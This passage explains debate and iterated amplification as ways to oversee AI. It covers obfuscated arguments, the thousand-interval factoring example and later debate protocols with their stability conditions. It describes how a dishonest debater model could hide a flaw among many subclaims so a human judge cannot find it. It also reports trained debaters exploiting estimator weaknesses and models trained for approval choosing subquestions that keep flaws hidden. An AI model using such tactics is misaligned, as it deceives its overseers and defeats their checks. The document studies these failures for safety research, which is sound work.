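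The saving depends on the heuristic being able to answer the questions. If it returns "I don't know" to every question, Alice can make up 1,000 answers of which exactly one is false, without knowing which. For example, she can divide the possible factors of a large number into 1,000 intervals and say that none of them contains a factor. Bob then needs every answer expanded, and the debate again takes a million steps.

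An expert may know an answer and still be unable to find the mistake in an argument against it. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that laypeople lack, and often trust them because of experience. An argument in simpler terms may be organised so differently from the expert's own thinking that the expert's knowledge doesn't help them find the mistake.

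On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well in training. In a debate, the model could report how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and its opponent could dispute whichever figure is wrong. But an efficient model would have discarded those details. If two copies of a model that reads X-rays debated a rule about shadows, neither would have a record of which images the rule had got wrong.

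### Could a judge spot the trick?

When Barnes and Christiano published their findings, a commenter proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. An expert may feel that one approach to a physics problem is messy and another is clean, and their only basis for this may be having solved many problems. Barnes told AXRP that a mechanics argument might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are generally simpler, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics. A judge has the same problem in any field they haven't studied.

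Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is obfuscated. An obfuscated argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but honest arguments often do too. An honest debater may have reached the answer by intuition and shortcuts, and must either justify these to the judge or replace them with a longer argument. Length doesn't distinguish the two either, because the honest argument trees were also long and also depended on many steps being right.

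One commenter noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater's probabilities spread the doubt equally over the parts, as anyone's would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The debater's knowledge of physics had not helped in the search for the flaw. Comparing a debater's probabilities with those of such a person is a good test of whether a debate is using what the debaters know, although it requires someone who already knows that the conclusion is false.

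Another proposal was to have both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate and let each quote the other's. The honest debater could then look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest one could not invent new support later. According to the reply, this would work and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write out in full, so it still gives only MA.

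Physics might also be a special case. A commenter was surprised that experts could so often build flawed arguments that equally good experts couldn't fault, and wondered whether this would happen in other fields. Nobody had tested this systematically. The respondent added that models might be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally very good at it, in which case experiments with people would understate the problem.

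A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that obfuscation may be possible only in circumstances researchers could learn to recognise. The dishonest debater has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves, which is easy with factors but may often be hard. For instance, a model that learned to translate from monolingual texts alone might soon contradict itself if it lied about a translation.

The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. Whenever the task is to find the best option, Alice can offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually beat her by working longer, and the judge can learn something from whether the answer changes when one side has more resources. Factoring is a harder case because there are few partial results short of finding the factor, so extra work may leave Bob no closer to winning.

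### Barnes and Irving on the evidence

Barnes returned to the question when Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced new debate rules designed to cope with obfuscation. She was impressed by the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The guarantee that an honest debater can win under these rules holds only if the true answer has an argument that small errors don't upset, and nobody knew how many questions have one. She also found the full paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), a bit misleading.

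Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, asked Barnes whether she had already seen obfuscation as a problem only for completeness. She said she always had, because a judge can restore soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. But honest debaters can then no longer defend true answers with arguments that look like obfuscated ones.

She was less sure of her findings than she had been in 2020. She wrote that it was "definitely plausible" that, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised, her general recipe for obfuscated arguments doesn't work. The proof about the four leaves holds, but it assumes that neither debater can guess whether its statements are true. If experts can usually tell which of two relevant claims about physics is more doubtful, the error will not stay hidden for many levels.

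Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that no single mistake would defeat their case. If so, part of the apparent limit of debate came from those debaters' tactics. Still, she thought it was easy to find questions for which no compact and robust argument exists, though she was unsure how common they are.

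She also saw hope in rules for determining whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Someone who understands the mathematics can quickly judge whether a proposed lemma in a proof about a primality test is right, but the same understanding doesn't help them guess which interval to suspect in a list of intervals said to contain no factors. With such rules, a judge could trust some long and fragile arguments without checking every step.

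Irving agreed with her and said that later experiments on supervising AI, with or without debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that as a result too little experimental work had gone into the details. He hoped for more debates with human participants and for sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she wanted experimenters to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. A study designed only to show a statistically significant improvement over a baseline needs many examples, so each one has to be quick and shallow, which leaves no room for an argument with thirty nodes and one hidden mistake.

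## Whether the same problem defeats amplification

Obfuscated arguments were found in debates where one side was trying to win with a false answer. Barnes and Christiano suspected "an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate", even though everyone in an amplification tree is trying to help. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is another name for iterated amplification. They explained only how the problem arises in debate.

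### The short argument

A reader of the post asked how the problem might matter for amplification. The reply, which seems to have come from Barnes, made two points:

- The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.
- A tree built on such a decomposition can produce a wrong answer, and people can't always tell it from a good tree with a right answer unless they unpack the whole tree.

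The reply also promised a full post on the subject, which does not seem to have appeared. Another reader later couldn't find it and asked whether it was still a draft, and whether this problem was the main reason researchers seemed to have lost interest in amplification. Nobody in the thread answered either question.

There is also no amplification experiment comparable to the physics debates, so the case against amplification rests on analogy and worked examples. Barnes told AXRP that acting out a tree of 30 questions would take 30 people, because nobody in the tree may know the whole context. A debate over the same tree takes two debaters and a judge, which was one reason the team studied debate.

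### A thousand intervals

Suppose a person wants to know whether a 617-digit number is prime, and doesn't know that it is the product of two large primes. The natural first step is to look for factors, so the person splits the range from 2 to the number's square root into 1,000 intervals and asks the model whether each interval contains a factor.

One interval contains the smaller of the two primes, and the other 999 contain no factor. The model can't factor a number this large, so it can't tell which interval contains the factor. If it has to say yes or no, its best answer is "no" every time, which is right in 99.9% of cases. The person reads a thousand confident answers and concludes that the number is prime, which would follow if all the answers were right. The model then trains on "prime" as the answer to the original question.

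Nobody lied, and the person made no mistake in logic. The decomposition is valid, because correct answers to all 1,000 questions would show whether the number is prime. If the number had been prime, the person would have seen the same answers and reached the right conclusion. To tell the two cases apart by unpacking the tree, they would have to search intervals that each contain about 10³⁰⁵ numbers.

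HCH would get this question right. Its copies could keep splitting the intervals until each copy had one division to do, and the copy that divided by the smaller prime would report a factor. The error appears when a trained model replaces that tree. Suppose the model is trained to judge whether candidates divide the number, and the candidates are picked at random from the one interval containing the factor. The correct answer is "yes" for about one candidate in 10³⁰⁵, so training will never include one, and a model that always outputs "no" will make no errors during training.

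Strong factored cognition, as Shah defined it, holds if a person can find subquestions whose correct answers lead to the right conclusion. Amplification can still fail in that case, because it also needs subquestions that the model can learn to answer.

The failure may even train the model out of a correct answer it could already give. A model that can run a quick test for primes would have answered "composite" if the person had asked it directly, but amplification trains it on the combined answer, which teaches it to say "prime". Amplification therefore favours the wrong answer in this example, whereas Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism that uses a manageable number of human judgements and favours the correct answer whenever the model can find it efficiently.

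### Would probabilities help?

The person could ask for probabilities instead of a yes or no. A model that can determine that the number is composite, but can't narrow down where the factor lies, would give each interval a 0.1% chance of containing it. If the person treats the 1,000 answers as independent, they will calculate a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, probability that every interval is empty. That is better than certainty that the number is prime, but the true probability is zero. The answers aren't independent, because the factor has to be in exactly one interval.

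Barnes and Christiano had met this problem in debate, where an honest debater may know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which is false. They required debaters to answer each of a player's questions on the assumption that the player's earlier answers were right. A person in amplification could similarly list the earlier answers in each new question. The model would then give the first interval a 0.1% chance of containing the factor, the 501st a 0.2% chance and the 999th a 50% chance. It would be certain about the last interval, since the factor must be in one of them and the person has ruled out all the others.

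The person would correctly conclude that the number is composite, although the interval the model chose would almost certainly be wrong. The conclusion is correct only because the model had already reached the answer by another method. The thousand questions add no evidence, and the person is left trusting the model, which decomposition was supposed to avoid.

### A bad choice made on purpose or by accident

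In a debate, Alice chooses such intervals on purpose. In the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this tactic as breaking an easy problem into difficult or even intractable subproblems. The person in amplification arrives at the same intervals just by thinking about what "prime" means.

A much better decomposition exists. If an odd number N is prime, then dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N always leaves a remainder of 1. To test 91, for example, a person needs the remainder of 2⁹⁰, which they can reach by repeatedly squaring, with an extra doubling where the exponent requires it:

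| Power of 2 | Remainder after dividing by 91 |
|---|---|
| 2² | 4 |
| 2⁵ | 32 |
| 2¹¹ | 46 |
| 2²² | 23 |
| 2⁴⁵ | 57 |
| 2⁹⁰ | 64 |

The last remainder is 64, not 1, which shows that 91 isn't prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this test, but an odd prime never fails it. A 617-digit number takes about 2,000 squarings, few enough to check every one.

The question "Is this number prime?" doesn't suggest asking about powers of 2. The person has to know the theorem behind the test, or know that such a theorem exists and ask for it. Strong factored cognition requires the person to know this, but weak factored cognition doesn't. The interval example shows that the strong version is more demanding than it first appeared, because the person must find a decomposition that fits what the model can do, and so must know something about the model as well as the question.

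The intervals leave nothing out, so this failure differs from the biased hiring decision, where the person forgot to ask about the name on the résumé.

With primes, the person can easily fix this by asking the model how mathematicians usually check large numbers, and the model will describe the test. The problem is harder to fix with physics puzzles, because an expert may know to start with energy rather than forces only from long experience. Someone without that experience could easily start with forces, and every question they asked would look sensible. They could ask the model which approach to take, but they would have no argument by which to judge its advice.

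Barnes told AXRP she hoped that a separate method, imitative generalization, might eventually supply this kind of knowledge. A model would go through its training data once and record what it learned in a form people could consult, including which physics questions suit which kind of argument. Amplification or debate could then use this record. She said nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work in practice.

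One commenter on the 2020 post agreed that amplification would go wrong whenever it happened to use an obfuscated decomposition, but wasn't sure how much this would matter in practice, and thought that techniques for making models robust might deal with it. One simple technique would be to have several people decompose the same question separately. If one looks for factors and another calculates remainders, their answers of "prime" and "composite" will conflict, which shows that something is wrong but not which answer to believe. If nine people out of ten look for factors, a majority vote will pick the wrong answer.

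### When a model proposes the subquestions

A model that learns to ask questions by imitating people will look for factors if they do. To do better, it has to learn from results, and then the choice of reward matters. If the reward depends on whether the person finds the combined answer convincing, a thousand confident "no" answers about possible factors may receive as much reward as a correct calculation of remainders.

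A Questioner trained adversarially has a better incentive because it is rewarded for catching the model in a contradiction. Once the model has said that N is prime, the Questioner can ask for the remainder when 2ᴺ⁻¹ is divided by N. But finding that question takes the same ability that debate requires of an honest debater, so amplification would relax its own assumption about people by adopting debate's assumption about the models.

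A model might also choose better questions than a person because it has access to the computation behind its own answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that in recursive debate, the AI's own short computation guides the search through the much longer version that a person could judge. A human questioner can't see the short computation. A model that had just run a remainder test could propose questions about remainders and about why the test works, which would give amplification the same guide that debaters have.

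Letting each copy of the model answer "I can't tell" would also help, because the person would get that reply for all 1,000 intervals, realise that the decomposition was useless, and try another. But the same thing would happen with a number that really was prime, unless somebody found a better way to prove it. The model would also have to recognise when it couldn't tell, and training in which "no" was always correct does little to encourage that.

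Flaws can again be hidden by strategy rather than by accident if the model is trained for a person's approval, as it is in some mixtures of amplification and debate. This training rewards any answer whose flaws the person can't find. If the model also proposes the subquestions, it is rewarded for choosing ones that keep those flaws hidden, much as Alice is.

### What happened to debate's advantage

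Irving and colleagues thought in 2018 that debate might do better than amplification when people can't come up with good enough subquestions. Obfuscated arguments could have removed, preserved, or reversed that advantage.

Barnes came closest to saying that debate had lost its advantage, telling AXRP in 2021 that it has "basically the same set of limitations" as amplification. She expected developers to end up using something more like amplification, and valued debate mainly because it was easier to think about and to test with people. She said Irving was more inclined to think that they would use debate itself.

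Her earlier writing with Christiano about the two methods supports the same conclusion. They had once hoped that either method could verify intractably large arguments. After the experiments, they thought the methods might work only for arguments that were small compared with the computation used in training, or that could survive many errors. They also believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

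The opponent in a debate adds nothing when every step of an argument has to be right and neither debater has any idea where the flaw is. Barnes noted that a single model whose branches are picked at random does just as well in that case. She was less sure what happens when an argument includes alternative routes to its conclusion, so that it can still hold if some steps fail.

Neither Barnes nor Christiano claimed that debate lost its advantage in finding decompositions, and it doesn't follow from what they said. Two methods can need the same kind of tree and still differ in who can find one. Someone who has never heard of the remainder test is no better at finding a decomposition that uses it just because debaters also need subquestions they can answer.

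Harth still favoured debate after reading about the problem. He tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent without relying on brute force, and he gave debate about an 80% chance of not failing for a fundamental reason. He found the experimental results disheartening and the difficulty of locating a lie "quite serious", but he considered that difficulty a practical problem. He also admitted that his 80% was inflated, because debate might fail for practical reasons before anyone discovered a fundamental one. His preference therefore applies mostly to ideal debaters, who can search everything and never lose track of a flaw.

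The newer work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives a better reason to think that debate keeps some advantage, although they compare their rules with earlier forms of debate, not with amplification. Under their rules, an honest debater needs to find only one suitable decomposition. A debater who offers an unsuitable one loses on average, even when the answer is true, so training rewards the search for a better one. Ordinary amplification provides no such correction for a person who splits the problem into intervals. Suitability is a demanding condition, however, because the subproblems must be solvable and the conclusion must be stable when the subanswers are slightly off.

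Nobody seems to have published the claim that obfuscation reversed the advantage. The closest is another remark Barnes made to AXRP. She said that a winning dishonest strategy in debate corresponds to a problem that amplification might have, and that if no dishonest strategy can win or force a draw, amplification should work. Taken literally, this means that any conditions that make debate safe also make amplification safe, but not necessarily the reverse, so debate would be the more demanding method. That seems too strong. Honest debaters might win every debate about primes because they know the remainder test, while amplification still fails with a person who doesn't know it. Barnes worried in the interview that she was moving too freely between the methods and might be missing important details.

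A better argument for a reversal is that debate rewards dishonest debaters for finding bad decompositions. Suppose a question has 100 natural decompositions, five of which contain subquestions that the models can't answer. A person who picks one at random gets a bad one 5% of the time, whereas a dishonest debater trained to win will look for one of the five and usually find it. Barnes suspected that even people would become very good at inventing obfuscated arguments if they trained for debate. Amplification doesn't reward this as long as the model only imitates.

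The 5% figure is invented, and with primes most people would try the bad decomposition first. Amplification also gives nobody a reason to object. In a debate, Bob can tell the judge that the number is composite and lay out his 2,000 squarings. A judge who can check them all has good grounds to rule for him, whatever Alice says about her intervals.

The argument for a reversal is stronger when the honest side has only a long argument in which every step matters. If the models can answer every subquestion in it correctly, but the judge has been fooled before and now rejects any argument too long to check, the honest debater loses. In amplification nobody claims that there is a hidden flaw, so if the person happened to choose that decomposition, the correct answers would combine into the right conclusion, though the person couldn't know that the decomposition was a good one.

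## What repaired debate protocols require of a decomposition

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers published three debate protocols meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. Each comes with a proof that honest debaters do well, but the proof holds only if the tree of subquestions meets certain conditions. These conditions apply to the whole tree, including the branches no judge visits.

### Writing out the whole argument

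*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with hidden flaws by making Alice write out her entire argument. The protocol starts from a plan that a person could follow with enough time, in which some steps call for human judgement. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the plan, and the debaters do little more work than carrying out the plan would take.

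Bob can always find an error because the plan determines what each step should produce. He carries out the plan himself and looks for the first place where Alice's record differs from his own. This works even if Alice has unlimited computing power. But it requires Bob to predict accurately what a person would say at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that this may overestimate the models' ability.

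Alice's trick with the thousand intervals fails under these rules, because she would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions to show that none of the intervals contains a factor of a 617-digit number. Bob can show that the number is composite by writing out about 2,000 squarings.

In the basic version, the person asking the question supplies the plan, so a person does the decomposing, as in amplification. In another version Alice supplies the plan, so debate keeps its advantage in finding decompositions. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice proposes a plan for finding out, justifies each part, and carries it out. She might search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what is left. Bob can object to any of this, including the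 justification.

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Alice states the probability that a person would say it does. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from 75%. Errors too small for this test to catch could still add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires a plan in which shifting the probability of each human judgement by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ.

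The number of human judgements in a debate grows with K². In a plan of T steps, K can be about as large as T, but the method saves judgements only if K is well below the square root of T. The theorem is also a better guide to how the number of judgements grows than to how large it is. Even when K is 1, the sample size in the published protocol comes to millions of judgements.

The larger burden falls on the debaters, who can no longer follow one path through the tree and leave the rest unwritten. In a debate about a large piece of software, the programmer would have to supply documentation that already answered every objection a reviewer might raise.

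### A round of prover-estimator debate

In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which again follows a single path. They corrected their definition of stability and their main theorem in July 2026, and this paragraph describes the corrected version. Alice, the prover, breaks up the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the flaw in her argument. Alice has to say where his estimates are wrong.

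The debate starts with Alice answering yes or no and Bob stating the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small starting reward if it matches her answer. Each round deals with one claim, for which Bob has already given a probability:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
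2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A random draw with that probability decides whether the subclaim counts as true in this round, and Bob can take the earlier draws into account.
4. A fixed rule combines the draws into a verdict on the claim. If the verdicts differ on average from Bob's earlier probability, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
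5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round a person judges the claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, where the designers choose ρ in advance.

Suppose Alice says that a large number is prime and offers her thousand intervals. Bob has run a quick test, so he gives "prime" a probability of zero. He doesn't know where the factor is, so he says that exactly one interval contains it and that all of them are equally likely. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. She then picks an interval and says that the 99.9% probability Bob gave to its being empty is too low. She is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time, but she loses 0.999 when she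 picks the interval with the factor, so on average she gains nothing. Bob only has to be accurate about his own uncertainty, whereas the older rules required him to find the factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can use computing power comparable to hers to choose probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. Their proof builds Bob's strategy step by step, starting with estimates that treat all possibilities as equally likely. If Alice could exploit some pattern in the estimates, the construction adjusts them to remove it, and it repeats this until no such pattern is left.

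Nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because every adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The bound on his computing power also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round. For q subclaims it includes a factor of at least 2²ᵠ, which is about a million for ten subclaims and more than 10⁵⁹ for ninety-nine.

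Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in a post, a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes both debaters can draw on the same set of heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He did not expect the result to hold if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob.

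### What the honest prover needs

The guarantee for an honest Alice has two conditions. The first is that she can correctly answer the original question and every subquestion in the tree. Her strategy is to pick the subclaim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth, so she needs to know the truth about every subclaim.

This is close to what amplification requires of its model, which has to answer whatever subquestions the person poses. Irving explained in the same discussion why the condition is needed. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem so that a huge number of new subquestions all bear on the same answer. Such a decomposition would easily pass a stability test but would be worthless to debaters who couldn't answer the new subquestions.

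The other condition is stability, which means that small errors in the subanswers cannot grow too much in the conclusion. Suppose every subanswer in Alice's decomposition is right, and Bob gives each a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The decomposition is ρ-stable if these estimates can never commit Bob to a probability of more than ρε that the conclusion is wrong, however he supposes the errors to be related.

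For example, suppose a conclusion is true only if 20 claims are all true, and they are. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each claim is then off by only 5 percentage points, but together his estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false. The error has grown by a factor of 20, so ρ is 20.

The 2025 definition required ρ to be below 1, which meant a conclusion had to be more reliable than the subanswers behind it. But errors can occur together. If Bob says there is a 10% chance that all the subclaims are false at once, each of his estimates is off by 10 points, and so is the conclusion. The corrected definition allows ρ to be 1 or more, but training takes more compute as ρ increases.

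Barnes had commented on the 2025 post that the definition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano published in 2020. The correction stops excluding arguments with accumulating errors outright, but it doesn't make long ones practical.

### Why a false answer loses without stability

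The argument with 20 true claims shows what can go wrong for an honest Alice. Suppose the debate has only one split and the designers have set ρ to 4. If Bob is honest, he says the conclusion is certainly true, and Alice collects only the starting reward of 1/ρ², or 0.0625.

Bob can do better by lying about the conclusion, which is true. He says that it is certainly false and that exactly one of the 20 claims is false, and he gives each claim a 95% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4, and she has already lost the starting reward. She can pick any claim and correctly say that 95% is too low, but that earns her only 0.05. Bob's lie therefore cuts her reward from 0.0625 to 0.05.

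If the designers had set ρ to 20, Bob would lose 0.0025 by being honest and would still lose 0.05 by telling the same lie, so he would tell the truth. But the starting reward, which separates a right answer from a wrong one in training, would be 25 times smaller. In general, the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels.

An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice. Bob needs only estimates that she can't improve on, and he can produce those whatever decomposition she uses, as he did with the thousand intervals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the method needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice knows a true answer but has only a fragile argument for it, the protocol may not reward her for giving that answer. Developers could notice this, because her average reward would fall below a known level.

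That reassurance weakens if developers make arguments stable artificially. For example, they could back each claim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. Three studies that used the same faulty data would count as three votes, even though all three would be wrong for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a human judge could recognise such a case.

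### Sampling the subclaims

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules for the same kind of tree. Alice splits the claim and gives an answer to every subclaim. If Bob shows that her decomposition is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the subclaim that the debate ends on.

Bob measures sensitivity using fractional block sensitivity. A set of Alice's answers is "sensitive" if changing all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the answers. It equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

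In the earlier example where a majority of 99 papers settles a claim, at least 17 of Alice's 66 favourable answers must change to overturn it. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 4. If she has only 50 favourable answers, each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

Bob samples each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive set, because correcting all of them would correct the conclusion. Their total weight is at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them, even if he has no idea which they are. Over d levels his chance of following a lie to the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ, and the number of debates he needs grows as ρᵈ:

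| How the 99 subclaims support the claim | ρ | ρ³, for a tree three levels deep |
|---|---|---|
| One true subclaim is enough, and Alice names one | 1 | 1 |
| A majority is enough, and Alice says 66 are true | About 4 | About 64 |
| A majority is enough, and Alice says 50 are true | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 have to be true | 99 | 970,299 |

A 95% chance of exposing a false answer at depth three would require about 190 debates when ρ is 4 and about 374,000 when ρ is 50. The whole tree has 970,299 leaves.

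The last row shows why sampling saves no work on a chain of "and" steps. When every subclaim has to be true, each one is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is the number of subclaims. If the whole tree is like this, ρᵈ equals the number of leaves, and sampling takes no less work than checking them all. Splitting the argument differently doesn't help, since with a million necessary steps ρᵈ is a million whether the tree has ten branches at each of six levels or a hundred at each of three.

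A few "and" steps in an otherwise robust tree do less damage. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 claims to be true, and each rests on about two thirds of 99 papers. If the rules allow a ρ of 20, Bob has about a one in 80 chance of reaching a lie, although the tree has 1,980 leaves. For long mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead suggest that the debaters write the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

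The new rules have stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They work for each question, not just on average, and following them honestly is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. They also require much less of Bob, who has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims but doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true.

Repaired debate protocols require no less of Alice. In a debate of three levels with 99 subclaims each, she states only 297 answers, but she must be able to answer correctly anywhere in a tree with nearly a million leaves. Every step in the tree must also stay within the permitted sensitivity. If the limit is 4 and 50 out of 99 papers actually support her, she loses even though her answer is true, as soon as Bob points out how close the vote is.

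### The limit for any protocol

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better on such trees. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see the whole tree, question Alice freely and find out what people would say about m of the leaves. If every step in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, then some change to the human judgements on the leaves reverses the right conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting the original conclusion by at most m/ρᵈ. The checker seldom looks at the changed leaves, and everything else appears the same.

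A checker who wants to be right 95% of the time in both situations must therefore examine at least 0.9 × ρᵈ leaves. For a tree three levels deep, that is 58 leaves if ρ is 4 and 112,500 if ρ is 50. Doubly-efficient debate does not avoid this limit, because Bob must go through every step even though the judge checks only one, and the judgements Bob predicts for himself are included in the count.

The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn what people would say about a leaf is to ask them about that leaf. It also assumes that no two leaves contain the same question. Real judgements often follow patterns. Someone who discovers that a laboratory invented its data has reason to doubt all of its papers without reading each one. If debaters know such patterns, they may find flaws faster than the limit allows.

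Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to drop the black-box assumption. They doubt that the methods that work for ordinary computer programs will carry over, because that would require something like reading the code behind human judgement.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how more structure could remove the need for an opposing debater. If the answers to all possible questions came from a low-degree polynomial, a single model could prove its conclusion to a checker who looked up just one answer. Human judgement is unlikely to have this structure, but the paper presents the result as a step towards handling judgements that a simple model could learn to predict.

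Their other result drops this assumption about the answers and instead requires that the conclusion stay the same if any small fraction of the human judgements changed. A single model can then convince a checker who spot-checks some of the judgements, and the smaller that fraction is, the more the checker has to check. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to look at all of them.

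So stability is needed whenever someone relies on many judgements after examining only a few, with or without a second debater. If a decomposition is stable, a second debater may not even be necessary, although Chen and colleagues require everyone to know the whole computation in advance. Li and colleagues let Alice work out her tree during the debate.

### Can models learn to debate this way?

The debate theorems show that honest debaters have good strategies, but a training method also has to produce debaters who use them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier work mostly ignored this, and that debate theory should study what models can learn rather than the hardest problems a debate could settle in principle.

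They also doubt that more computation will be the main reason future models are superior. They think AI is unlikely ever to solve the worst cases of problems like finding a huge group of mutual friends. When a model does well on a problem that is hard in general, as AlphaFold does with the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If so, we can learn little from a result about PSPACE about what trained debaters will be able to do.

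In this model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know how the judge decides, and they never see the true answers, so they have to learn from the verdicts alone.

In one of their examples, a single question recurs, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the right answer. With the other, weaker argument, the judge accepts whatever the Responder says. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. If the Responder agrees, the judge approves the wrong answer every time, and the Proposer has no reason to change.

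A Responder trained to win may still have no incentive to object. If designers measure it by the number of rounds it loses in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, because the Proposer might be right every time. Debaters trained on that measure can be wrong in a quarter of all rounds on average, however long training lasts. If the measure instead ignores rounds that the Responder could not have won, the Responder does best to object every time, and the debaters make at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

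Changing the measure is not always enough. In another example, opposed debaters can still be wrong half the time, whereas debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. The competition that is supposed to expose flaws can therefore slow learning. Cooperating debaters, like the copies of a model in amplification, do not compete with each other.

Errors by the judge also lead to more extra mistakes than errors in ordinary online learning do. Lechner and colleagues show that if the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k errors, the extra mistakes are roughly proportional to k alone.

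These examples are small and artificial, and none involves a tree of subquestions. They prove that training can fail even when a good strategy exists, but not that it usually will. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) provides some experimental support for the concern. Models trained on prover-estimator games settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no useful information. The incentives in the theorem did not reliably lead training to the honest outcome.

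### The whole tree in debate and in amplification

In his replies to readers of Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving described debate and amplification as ways to speed up the evaluation of a very large computation, which one could in principle evaluate by following every branch. He divided the question of safety into whether the full computation would give acceptable results even with small errors, and whether debate training would produce something close to it.

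If judging every leaf of the full tree would give the wrong answer, a debate that checks only some of the leaves can't correct it. One reader imagined people who always find negative-sounding claims improbable and positive-sounding ones probable. If they judge the leaves, an overly cheerful answer can win even when every leaf is checked. Irving agreed that such a systematic bias could defeat the method before the debate rules came into play, though some rules might work despite certain kinds of bias.

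The claim that debate assumes little about the tree therefore holds only for the judge. In all three protocols, the judge can settle a debate by looking at one small part of the tree, but an honest Alice must either write out the whole argument or know a stable tree in which she can answer every question. The weak factored cognition hypothesis, which says only that a checkable tree exists, is not enough for any of these protocols.

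None of these theorems covers iterated amplification. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) has a similar name and proves a bound on how errors accumulate, but the bound is for a model that, at inference time, proposes several possible next steps and tries to select a good one, not for a model that trains on answers it helped a person assemble.

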